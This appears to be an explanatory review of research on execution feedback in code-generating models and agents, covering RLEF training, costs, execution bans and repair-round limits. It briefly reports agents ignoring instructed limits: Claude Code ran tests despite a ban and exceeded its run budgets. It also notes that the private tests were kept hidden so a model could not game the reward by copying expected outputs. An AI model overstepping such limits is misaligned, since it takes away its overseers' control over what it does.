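The 2023 systems put execution feedback in the prompt and relied on the model's existing ability to use it. At equal budgets, this often did no better than sampling new programs from scratch, partly because models kept resubmitting nearly the same program. In *RLEF* (reinforcement learning from execution feedback), Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to use the feedback. The model attempts a problem several times, receiving test results between attempts, and training then adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

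### One training episode

Gehring and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 models on CodeContests, a set of hard problems from programming competitions. Each problem has public tests, which contestants can see, and private tests, which they can't. An episode runs as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a Python program.
2. A script runs the program on the public tests. If any test fails, the script shows the model the input and what went wrong (a wrong output, an exception, or too much time or memory) and asks it to try again.
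3. The episode ends when a program passes the public tests, or after three programs.
4. The script also runs the last program on the private tests. The reward is 1 if it passes every test and −1 if it fails any. A response without valid code costs 0.2.

The private tests never appear in the conversation. Otherwise a model could earn the reward by copying the expected outputs into its program.

In one example, a problem asks for the largest remainder from dividing one number between l and r by another in that range that is no larger. For 8 and 26 the answer is 12, but the trained 70B model's first program printed 13. After seeing this, the model wrote a program that tried every divisor, which would have taken about two minutes on the largest public test. The next message reported only that execution took too long. The model replaced the loop with a formula, and the third program passed all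 the tests.

The update uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A second network estimates V(cₜ), the reward to expect given the conversation cₜ so far. The advantage of the response at turn t is

Aₜ = (sum of rewards from turn t onwards) − V(cₜ)

Suppose the network predicts a reward of −0.6 after a failed first program, and the second program passes every test, for a reward of 1. The advantage is 1.6, so the update makes that repair more likely in similar conversations. A penalty for drifting from the original model, omitted here, keeps the changes moderate. A success on the third attempt gets the same reward as one on the first, so training does little to favor a correct first program.

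Imitation did not work as well as RLEF. When Gehring and colleagues trained the models to reproduce the final programs from 313,639 successful runs, test scores did not improve.

### Results with three programs per problem

The next table compares three independent programs with up to three written in sequence with feedback. In both cases, only one program counts as the answer. The comparison counts programs instead of tokens, which somewhat favours feedback because repair prompts are longer.

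| Problems solved (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | 8B after RLEF | Llama 3.1 70B | 70B after RLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests: independent | 11.8 | 9.7 | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| CodeContests: feedback | 10.5 | 16.0 | 27.4 | 40.1 |
| HumanEval+: independent | 65.3 | 67.5 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| HumanEval+: feedback | 63.9 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 80.4 |
| MBPP+: independent | 58.3 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 67.6 |
| MBPP+: feedback | 60.5 | 63.1 | 70.2 | 72.2 |

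Before training, feedback raised or lowered the CodeContests scores by about one point, but after training it added 6.3 points for the small model and 9.8 for the large one. (The paper's text gives the large model's score as 38.0 instead of 40.1, which would make its gain 7.7.) The models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the change in how much feedback helps is still informative.

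The models were trained only on CodeContests, and their skill at repair transferred unevenly to other benchmarks. On HumanEval+, the 70B model gained 5.4 points both with and without feedback, so its whole improvement could have come from writing better initial programs. On MBPP+, training raised the contribution of feedback from 3.3 to 4.6 points for the 70B model and from 2.2 to 6.1 for the 8B model.

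Training also helped less when the budget was large. With 100 programs per problem and ten submissions, the 70B model's CodeContests score rose only from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues think training made the model's programs less varied.

### Replacing the feedback with unrelated feedback

A model could do better with three attempts without reading the test results, just by writing three different programs. To check this, Gehring and colleagues showed the trained models errors from another problem, which they produced by running a wrong program for that problem on that problem's tests. The run still ended as soon as the model's program passed the real public tests, so only the feedback was false. If the model were merely trying again, the false feedback should not have affected its results.

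Without useful messages, the trained models repaired far fewer programs. Their pass@1 fell, and the drop grew with more turns, but their pass@10 fell only slightly. The models therefore seem to use the message to fix particular faults. They also seem to produce varied programs even without a useful message, and one of those programs is often right.

The drop probably overstates how much the real message helps, because an unrelated error can mislead a model as well as fail to inform it. A plain notice of failure, like the one in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, would be a better control. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another placebo-controlled study of small untrained models, did find useful information in execution results, but only enough to offset the harm from showing the model its failed program, and repair still did not beat fresh sampling.

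Gehring and colleagues also trained an 8B model without showing it any test results. It solved 10.9% of the CodeContests problems, compared with 16.0% with normal RLEF. However, this model always had to write three programs, even if an earlier one was right, so some of the difference may come from losing the signal to stop.

### Better first drafts or better repairs?

Training on thousands of programming problems might make a model better at programming in general, which would raise its score after three attempts even if it had learned nothing about repair.

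One way to test this is to train on single programs without feedback, and then allow repair. The 70B model trained this way solved 32.9% of the CodeContests problems in up to three attempts, compared with 27.5% before training and 40.1% after RLEF. Single-program training therefore accounts for 5.4 of the 12.6 points gained with RLEF. For the 8B model, it accounts for only 0.4 of 5.5 points.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with up to ten attempts, then paused runs partway through and had the original and trained models each write the next program from the same point. The trained model did better in only 46.8% of cases, and it was slightly worse at the start of a run.

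When a smaller model had first damaged the program, however, the trained version wrote the better next program in 67.3% of cases and went on to solve 38.5% of the problems, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version. Damage added on purpose may be easier to undo than mistakes caused by a model's own misunderstanding, but the contrast with the earlier result is strong evidence that this training improved repair more than drafting.

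It also means training can hurt performance when few calls are allowed. The table shows how often at least one of eight runs solved the problem.

| Problems solved (%) | 4B model: a quarter of the turns | 4B model: all ten turns | 8B model: a quarter of the turns | 8B model: all ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.0 | 48.3 | 42.8 | 56.8 |
| Trained with ten turns | 29.2 | 59.0 | 31.5 | 66.5 |
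| Trained with varying limits | 38.1 | 61.2 | 45.5 | 66.8 |

With few turns, ordinary training made both models worse. RLEF's 8B model had a similar trade-off on CodeContests, where its score with independent programs fell from 11.8% to 9.7%. In the last row, Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit at random during training and told the model how many turns remained. This removed the loss at low limits without reducing the scores at ten turns, so it seems a sensible default when you don't know how many calls an agent will have.

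### Do trained agents use fewer calls?

Since 2025, research has moved from models that write single programs to agents that work in whole repositories. Many of these studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it needs no second network to predict rewards.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, measured success and token use on SWE-bench Verified. They compared ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only success, with their own method, HERO, which also rewarded efficiency. The last column is tokens per task divided by the resolve rate.

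| Model | Training | Resolve rate (%) | Tokens per task (millions) | Tokens per resolved task (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 32.8 | 4.5 | 13.7 |
| | GRPO | 37.4 | 6.8 | 18.2 |
| | HERO | 40.0 | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 45.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| | GRPO | 47.0 | 5.9 | 12.6 |
| | HERO | 49.2 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | None | 57.2 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| | GRPO | 59.2 | 5.2 | 8.8 |
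| | HERO | 60.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

GRPO raised every model's resolve rate but also its token use. For the 35B model, each additional fix took about 115 million extra tokens. HERO raised the resolve rate further with about the same number of tokens as before training, or fewer.

HERO rewards low token use only on tasks that the model already resolves in most of its attempts, and it never gives a failed run a higher reward than a successful one. When Li and colleagues removed these safeguards, the 4B model's token use fell to 2.1 million per task, but its resolve rate dropped to 29.2%, lower than before training.

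*SWE-Master* (2026) also found that the average number of turns grew during reinforcement learning, which raised the resolve rate of its 32B model from 57.8% to 61.4%. Early on, about 20% of runs reached a limit without submitting a patch, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests. In about a quarter of those runs, the agent had already fixed the bug. The researchers changed the procedure to submit whatever patch existed at the limit, for half the usual reward.

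Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report the opposite trend in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing repositories, its success rate rose from 26.5% to 43.4% in their own runs, while the median number of steps fell from 150 to 98. On Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks, its success rate rose from 1.4% to 12.1%, while the median fell from 102 steps to 78.

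The reward was the share of requested checks that the result passed, or zero if it broke anything that had worked before. It included no bonus for short runs. Before training, the model's median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature.

Better testing seems to explain part of the gain. One task required default values to work in both named and anonymous functions. The untrained model supported and tested only anonymous functions, so its tests passed even though the code was incomplete. The trained model started with the named-function example in the task description. Mehta and colleagues chose such cases from tasks that only the trained model solved, so the cases don't show how common the change was. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and they ran each benchmark once.

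Training can therefore increase or decrease the number of calls an agent makes. Kimi's runs were very long to begin with, which left more to cut. Steps are also not the same as tokens. To save money, rewarding efficiency directly looks safer.

### The cost of running tests during training

RLEF's training took about 20 hours on 288 Nvidia H100 GPUs for the 8B model (5,760 GPU-hours) and 2,304 for the 70B model (46,080 GPU-hours). More than half the GPUs generated programs instead of updating weights. Training the 8B model took about 3.1 million episodes, which required running up to 9.2 million programs.

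At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, training the 70B model would cost about $92,000. If the trained model saved 10 cents per task, it would take about 920,000 tasks to recover the money.

For repository agents, the final tests take a small share of the time. *Dockerless* (2026) measured an average of 2,308 seconds for the agent's run and 41–180 seconds for scoring the result, depending on whether tests or another model produced the score. The agent's run includes any tests the agent chose to run itself.

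Starting and operating the sandboxes also takes time. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, timed the same 150 actions on four kinds of system, excluding the model's own time. The fastest took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5. Over a million runs, that difference adds up to 5,316 hours of machine time. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes. They tested only one small repository, and a project with a slow test suite would take longer.

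Sandboxes also fail, so *SWE-Master* excludes runs whose container did not start. Otherwise, the model would lose reward for a fault unrelated to its code.

Some training methods need many more test runs. *MURPHY* (2025) extends GRPO by giving a failed program credit if the feedback on it leads to a successful repair. It generates several repairs for each failed program, then several more for each repair that fails. With eight programs at each branch and three turns, the last turn alone could require 512 programs. *MURPHY* discards the less informative branches before updating the weights, but this does not reduce the number of test runs because those programs have already been generated and tested.

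## Fixing repository bugs with and without running code

Training can teach a model to use test results well, but an agent in a repository can also read the bug report, search the code and look at how similar functions work. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, measured what execution adds by giving agents the same bugs with and without permission to run code. The agents fixed almost as many bugs when they weren't allowed to run code.

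### How often agents run tests

Lin and colleagues first counted the test runs in 7,745 public attempts at SWE-bench tasks by four agents using twelve models. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average. Averages for each pairing of agent and model ranged from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent that works through a command line, to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands. The choice of model accounts for much of this range, since GPT-5, also in OpenHands, averaged only 4.1.

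Some newer models test much later. GPT-4 ran over 40% of its tests in the first third of a conversation, while GPT-5.2 ran 2% in the first third and 76% in the last. This suggests that GPT-5.2 finds the bug by reading the code and mostly uses tests to check a patch it has already written.

Late test runs also pass more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, the pass rate rose from 42% in the first third to 72% in the last. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents write better-targeted tests as they learn about the bug. A simpler explanation is that the agent has usually changed the code by then and may have fixed the bug.

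### The same 200 bugs under five rules

The main experiment used the first 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified. It tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent tried every bug once under each of five rules, for a total of 3,000 attempts:

- Prohibited: the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers did not install the libraries that the project needs.
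- One run or three runs (two separate rules): the agent had a budget of one or three points. Running tests cost one point and running a script cost 0.3.
- Discouraged: the agent could run anything, but the prompt asked it to keep the cost in mind.
- Free: the prompt set no limits.

The agents could read, search and edit files under every rule.

| Bugs resolved out of 100 | Prohibited | One run | Three runs | Discouraged | Free |
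|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Across both benchmarks, Claude Code resolved four more bugs when it could run code freely than when it was banned from running code. Codex resolved one more, and OpenCode resolved the same number.

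The budgets were only instructions, and Codex followed them more closely than Claude Code did. With a budget of one run, Codex tried to run tests about 1.2 times per bug and Claude Code more than six times. Codex's results are therefore the better test of limiting execution. It resolved 140 bugs with the one-run budget, compared with 147 when execution was banned and 148 when it was unrestricted.

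### What four more bugs cost

The next table adds together the tokens each agent read and wrote.

| | Tokens per bug, prohibited | Tokens per bug, free | Saved by the ban (%) | Minutes per bug, prohibited | Minutes per bug, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 69,000 | 158,000 | 56.4 | 8.9 | 17.1 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 63,000 | 167,000 | 62.3 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| Codex, Lite | 409,000 | 473,000 | 13.5 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
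| Codex, Verified | 539,000 | 544,000 | 0.9 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 196,000 | 266,000 | 26.3 | 9.8 | 17.2 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 109,000 | 337,000 | 67.7 | 6.7 | 20.5 |

Banning code execution cut Claude Code's token use by more than half and its running time by about half. Codex saved much less because it used over 400,000 tokens per bug even without execution, and it ran tests only about three times per bug when allowed.

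For Claude Code, the marginal cost of execution is the number of extra tokens divided by the number of extra bugs resolved. Free execution used 89,000 more tokens per bug on Lite and 104,000 more on Verified. With 100 bugs in each set, that comes to

100 × 89,000 + 100 × 104,000 = 19.3 million tokens

for four more bugs, or about 4.8 million tokens each. Without execution, Claude Code used 13.2 million tokens to resolve 127 bugs, or about 104,000 each. An additional bug therefore cost about 46 times as much as an average one. It also took about eight more hours of running time, compared with 14 minutes per resolved bug under the ban.

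The net gain of four is uncertain because execution helped on 15 bugs and hurt on 11. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 fewer bugs fixed to 14 more. Even if the true gain were 14, each additional fix would take about 1.4 million tokens.

The four extra bugs fixed with execution cost about $28 each at the prices Gao and Peng paid for Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with $0.61 per bug fixed without it. Many companies would pay $28 to fix a bug, so execution could still be worth buying despite its high marginal cost. The more serious doubt is whether a second run would reproduce the four extra fixes.

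These dollar figures are probably too low. Gao and Peng's agents read about 1.9 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, whereas Claude Code's count is 128,000 with free execution. Claude Code's count probably leaves out tokens reread from the cache. Including them would probably raise the cost of execution further, because Claude Code took about twice as many turns with free execution. Codex's dollar cost is harder to estimate because its written tokens are almost exactly a quarter of its read tokens under every rule, which looks like an assumed split rather than a measurement.

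### Why execution changed so little

Across the three agents, 547 of the 600 comparisons had the same outcome whether the agent could run code freely or was banned from running it. In the rest, the agent fixed the bug only when it could run code in 29 cases and only under the ban in 24.

One reason is that the commercial agents could find the right files by reading. Lin and colleagues report that, with or without execution, these agents edited a correct file over 95% of the time on bugs they resolved both ways. That is weak evidence, because fixing a bug usually requires editing the right file. On the remaining bugs, which are a better test, Claude Code edited a correct file 85.7% of the time with free execution and 84.5% without, and Codex did so 90.9% and 89.1% of the time.

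Claude Code ran code before its first edit on 55% of the bugs it resolved both with and without execution, but only about half of those runs helped locate the fault, for example with a stack trace that named the file. The others failed because of the set-up or printed uninformative output.

When they could run code freely, Claude Code made a single edit on 54% of bugs and Codex on about 61%. Codex changed its code after a test run on only 31% of bugs, so it mostly used tests to confirm patches that it then left unchanged. If such a patch was right, the test run added cost without changing the result.

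The agent's tests often passed even when its patch was wrong. Lin and colleagues examined failures in which the agent had tested its patch and found at least one passing test run in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex.

The 81% comes from a group of 84 supposedly persistent failures, but Claude Code failed to resolve only 58 bugs under both rules. Adding the 26 bugs that it resolved under just one rule gives 84, so the group probably includes the 15 that it resolved only with free execution. Even if all 15 had a passing test, at least 50 of the 69 bugs that Claude Code failed to resolve with free execution (72%) also had one.

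The experiment included too few complicated fixes to show whether execution matters more for them. Of the 13 Verified bugs whose official fix changed four or more separate places, Claude Code resolved six without execution and three with it. Codex resolved eight either way.

### The open model with a budget of one run

OpenCode did best when limited to one run, resolving 31 of the 200 bugs, compared with 20 when running code was either banned or unrestricted. Lin and colleagues explain that test output can fill Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's 65,000-token context window, so a limit leaves more room for the code.

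That explanation doesn't fit how often OpenCode tried to run tests. It ignored the limit and made 11 to 13 attempts per bug, about as many as with free execution. Its token use under the limit was about the same on Verified and higher on Lite. The clearest difference is that it produced patches for 150 bugs with the one-run budget and only 106 with free execution. About 21% of the patches were right with the budget and 19% with free execution, so nearly all the gain came from submitting more patches.

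The prompt's wording may have caused this. It set a budget and included a warning that leaving any of it unused was a wasted opportunity, which might have encouraged the model to finish and check a patch. This explanation is worth testing, but the result is poor evidence that one test run is the right number for a weak model.

### Does the result hold up?

None of the six differences between free execution and the ban was statistically significant, but that doesn't show the two are equally good. Lin and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to see whether they could rule out a difference of more than five percentage points. Only Codex on Verified passed, and narrowly, with an interval from 0.8 points worse to 4.8 points better with execution. The other five comparisons were too imprecise to rule out a difference that large.

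Claude Code also broke the ban. It tried to run tests nearly 0.8 times per bug and got a usable result from about half of those attempts. The researchers therefore repeated the Verified experiment with test commands blocked in Claude Code's settings. It resolved 63 bugs, four fewer than with free execution. They report that it used 62% fewer tokens, which would mean that free execution took about 2.6 million extra tokens for each additional bug resolved.

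Memory could be another reason that agents manage without execution. The bugs come from well-known Python projects, and OpenAI's review found that models had memorised parts of some fixes. Lin and colleagues offer two arguments against this explanation, and neither is strong:

- An agent's patches with and without execution were usually different. Claude Code produced the same patch twice for 24% of bugs and Codex for 1%. This makes word-for-word recitation unlikely, but a model could remember which function was wrong and write the correction differently each time.
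- OpenCode's model finished training before the release of SWE-bench Verified. But Verified is a selection from the older SWE-bench, so its bugs and fixes were already public.

In a broader comparison that includes newer models, *Dockerless* tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. Each model ran both in a prepared environment and on a bare Linux system with only the repository. Removing the environment lowered the resolve rate by 7.1 points on average and 13.9 points at most. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 to 4 points on each benchmark, close to Claude Code's loss when researchers blocked its test commands.

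The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 59.6% to 50.2% on Verified, from 41.3% to 38.3% on Multilingual and from 32.3% to 26.0% on Pro. Agents on the bare system could still issue any command, so a complete ban on execution might have lowered scores further. These results suggest that execution helps slightly on ordinary repository bugs, and helps stronger models less.

More recent models can still benefit from good tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through a series of requests in the same repository, with the human-written tests for earlier requests either present or hidden. Access to the tests raised success by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. Part of the benefit came from the names and function signatures in the tests, which later code would rely on. An agent could learn these by reading the tests without running them.

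### When a wrong patch passes

On short programs, repair often goes wrong because the model wrote a test with the wrong expected answer. Repositories usually have many tests written by people, and most of their expected answers are right. But those tests missed the reported bug. Suppose a user reports that a date parser rejects "Sept" as an abbreviation, and no existing test tries it. The whole suite passes before the fix, and it will also pass after a wrong fix that breaks nothing else.

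*Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B at the moment the agent's tests first passed and checked each patch against the benchmark's hidden tests.

| Tests behind the first pass | Share of runs (%) | Correct patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The file or module where the hidden tests belong | 52 | 72 |
| Other tests in the repository | 21 | 60 |
| Only the agent's own script | 5 | 60 |
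| Could not be classified | 22 | 70 |

About 32% of these first passes were false, weighted by their share of runs. Choosing the right test file helped, but 28% of the patches were still wrong. Agents seldom corrected wrong patches by continuing to work. Among mini-SWE-agent runs whose own tests passed, 25–34% had a wrong patch at that point, and only 2–6% went on to produce a correct one.

Tests seem even less informative when agents build new features. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extended software in stages. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent passing its own test passed the hidden tests for the new feature, and the share fell to 24.5% when the previous stage had failed. The agents seldom noticed their earlier mistakes, so they kept building on faulty code.

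A failed self-test was also a poor guide to whether an attempt would succeed. In groups of attempts at the same stage that included both outcomes, 52.9% of attempts succeeded when the last self-test passed and 47.9% when it failed.

Some of these false passes come from unclear requirements rather than faulty logic. In 18% of the failed stages, the hidden tests did not compile, most often because the agent had chosen a different name, parameter or return type from the one the tests required. The agent could not have discovered the required name by running more tests of its own.

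### Asking agents for more tests or fewer

Existing tests tend to miss the reported bug, so it seems sensible to write a new one. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied how often six models wrote new tests on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All six used mini-SWE-agent, whose standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but lets the model decide how.

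| Model | Tasks with a new test file (%) | Tasks resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6 | 63.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file but scored within three points of the best model. It may still have run existing tests or typed short checks into the command line, which this count excludes.

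Much of what the agents wrote was closer to a debugging script than a test. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 statements per task that printed a value from the running program and about five that automatically checked a condition. The other four models that regularly wrote tests also wrote more print statements than checks. Printing a value doesn't require the model to write an expected answer, which could be wrong, but the model still has to judge whether the printed value is correct.

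Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt. They asked the two models that wrote the fewest tests to write at least one new test file per task, and asked two that wrote many to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Resolved before | Resolved after | Tokens read (%) | Tokens written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0 | +19.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7 | −1.5 |
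| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0 | −43.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9 | −14.0 |

When instructed to write tests, GPT-5.2 started writing them on 93% of tasks. The total number of bugs it resolved did not change, because it fixed 27 that it had previously missed but no longer fixed 27 others. Kimi made 35% fewer calls when it wrote no tests, and each call was shorter.

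None of the four changes in resolved bugs was statistically significant, but the two models that stopped writing tests both resolved slightly fewer, for a combined drop of 22 in 1,000 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% interval for the combined change from a loss of 5.0 percentage points to a gain of 0.6, so a small loss is more likely than no loss.

Each additional fix again took many tokens. If missing tests explain all the lost fixes, writing tests took about 12.9 million extra tokens per additional bug resolved for Kimi and about 12.0 million for DeepSeek. Without new tests, Kimi used an average of about 570,000 tokens per resolved bug and DeepSeek about 810,000.

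Agents could still run existing tests under the new instruction, so these figures apply only to writing new test files. The runs with the original prompt were public runs, and some used an older version of mini-SWE-agent or a different model provider, so the change of prompt may not explain the whole difference.

### Repository tasks where removing execution hurts

The bugs in SWE-bench are well suited to repair by reading code without running it, because the project is familiar, the faulty code already exists, and someone has described the problem. Running code should matter more when an agent has to write new code for an unfamiliar tool.

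*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing static-analysis checkers, which are programs that scan source code for a particular kind of flaw without running it. The agent sees a patch that fixed a known security flaw and has to write a checker that reports the flaw in the old version of the code but not in the repaired one. Normally it can compile the checker, run it on both versions and read the results.

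DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in OpenCode, attempted 300 of these tasks with and without that feedback.

| Tasks (%) | With execution feedback | Feedback hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Checker compiles | 92.7 | 67.3 |
| Checker tells the two versions apart | 90.7 | 41.7 |
| Checker meets every requirement | 39.7 | 13.3 |

Hiding the feedback reduced the number of successful checkers from 119 to 40. The agent averaged about 72 tool calls with or without it. The agent had to use the programming interfaces of specialised analysis tools, and compiler errors show when it has used one incorrectly. Scanning the two versions is also a much better test than most repositories provide for a new bug, because the task specifies what the checker should report on each version.

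He and colleagues warn that the two sets of runs took place under somewhat different conditions, so the missing feedback may not explain the whole drop. Hiding the library of instructions and examples lowered success even more, to 8.3%, and execution did not make up for the missing documentation.

Translating a whole repository into another programming language also seems to benefit from testing. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) used one agent to translate and another to run tests and diagnose failures. Removing the testing agent reduced test success by 30.3%, more than removing any other agent. The translating agent then had to do its own testing, so this comparison measures the value of a separate testing agent rather than the total value of running code.

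When the goal is to make code faster, as with GPU kernels, an agent can learn a lot by measuring. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) gave Claude Code, running a Qwen model, a tool for load tests and profiling on 65 tasks. Its average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, although it got worse on one of the systems. The higher score comes from a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

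*PerfAgent* (2026) suggests that profiling helps by leading agents to change low-level code more often. An agent that received profiler output after each attempt changed code in languages such as C on 48% of tasks, compared with 31% for an ordinary OpenHands agent. In one case, the profile led it to rewrite a text-replacement routine in C, which more than doubled the speedup to 5.56 times. The ordinary agent stopped at the first improvement it found in the original language.

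### What a test environment costs

Working test environments are hard to provide for many projects at once because each repository has its own installation procedure, and the resulting Docker images take up storage and need maintenance (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-World*). *Dockerless* points out that private and older projects may have no reproducible set-up or useful tests.

Agents can do some of the installation themselves. In *EnvPilot* (2026), four automated systems using DeepSeek-V3 set up between 44% and 75% of 112 repositories. The best one cost about $0.063 per repository. Dividing by its success rate gives roughly $0.08 per working environment, so the tokens cost little compared with fixing a bug.

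Time and failed installations are bigger problems. *MEnvAgent* (2026) reports that an earlier system, SWE-Factory, took an average of about 87 to 149 minutes per task, depending on the model and the group of tasks. Only 6–55% of its environments had tests that failed on the original bug and passed with the correct fix. This is a stricter requirement than a successful installation, but an agent needs such tests to know whether its patch works.

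Even in a prepared environment, set-up errors accounted for 15–34% of the commercial agents' test runs after their first edit in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents repeated the same tests on unchanged code in 50–83% of tasks, sometimes because they did not know the right test command or had cut off the output. The repeated tests accounted for at most 5.4% of the cost of a task, so preventing them would recover only a small part of the cost of execution.

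Sun and colleagues avoid building environments by training one model to predict what a command would print and another to predict the final test results. File searches and edits still run normally. An agent can train on this simulated feedback, but the model that predicts command output also takes the correct patch as input. That patch isn't available for a new bug, so the method is better suited to training than to everyday repair.

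How much an agent saves by not running code depends largely on whether a test environment already exists. A service that repairs bugs in thousands of unfamiliar repositories has to build and maintain an environment for each one, so it could save a lot by letting agents work without them. A team working on its own software usually has a test environment already, so running code mainly adds tokens and waiting time.

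When an agent repairs a bug only by reading code, someone still has to check the patch before using it. Lin and colleagues ran the official tests in containers to find out which patches were right. With execution banned during repair, more than a third of Claude Code's attempts failed those tests. A team can leave execution out of the repair loop and run its tests once at the end, which saves most of the tokens but still requires a working environment.

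## Limits on repair rounds, turns and tools

Lin and colleagues limited only code execution. Developers can also limit the whole loop by capping repair rounds or turns, removing tools, or ending each run once it looks finished. A limit is worthwhile only if the work it cuts would have achieved little.

### Ten rounds of repair in six tools

Most repair tools stop after a fixed number of rounds, often three or five, and their papers seldom justify the number. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six tool configurations for up to ten repair rounds each. The tests used three low-cost models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4o-mini, to write code, write tests and translate code. The basic loop in the table only returns errors to the model. LDB is the debugger that records a program's intermediate values.

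| Increase in tasks solved over the previous round (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Share of ten-round gain by round 3 | Share by round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 77 | 88 |
| LDB | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 96 | 97 |
| INTERVENOR | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 67 | 81 |
| CASCADE | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 94 | 96 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 91 | 97 |
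| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 97 | 98 |

The last two columns come from compounding the reported increases, so they are approximate.

Percentage gains are misleading when a tool starts from a low score. OpenCodeInterpreter's score rose 871% in the first repair round when the prompt left out the tests, and 4.6% when it included them. Without the tests, that round mostly gave the model information that the other prompt provided from the start.

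The number of newly solved tasks can also rise from one round to the next while the percentage increase falls. If the basic loop solved 10 tasks at first, a 266.7% increase would add about 27, and a further 92.2% increase would add about 34.

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that three to four rounds bring most of the gain from repair. Four looks safer, since it captures at least 81% of the gain for every tool. However, they did not repeat every run, and they tested no frontier models, which might need fewer rounds. They also did not compare an extra repair round with sampling a new solution, so their results don't show whether repair was the best use of the calls.

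### What each extra round buys

A more useful measure is the share of remaining failures that a round fixes. Arimbur reports the share of problems solved after each round for seven models on 257 MBPP problems. Averaging the models gives these figures:

| Repair round | Solved before (%) | Solved after (%) | Remaining failures fixed (%) | Calls per extra problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 45 | 2.2 |
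| 2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 19 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 13 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 4 | 25 |

An extra solution in the fourth round took more than ten times as many calls as one in the first round. Later calls may also cost more if the prompt includes all earlier attempts, though Arimbur's prompts contained only the latest attempt.

This decline is partly because the easy errors get fixed first. Suppose half the failures are easy and half are hard, and every round fixes 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The first round fixes 45% of all failures, and the next three fix 23%, 13% and 11% of those that remain. The first three figures are close to the measured ones, even though the model in this example never gets worse at repair. A falling success rate is therefore weak evidence that earlier attempts harm later ones.

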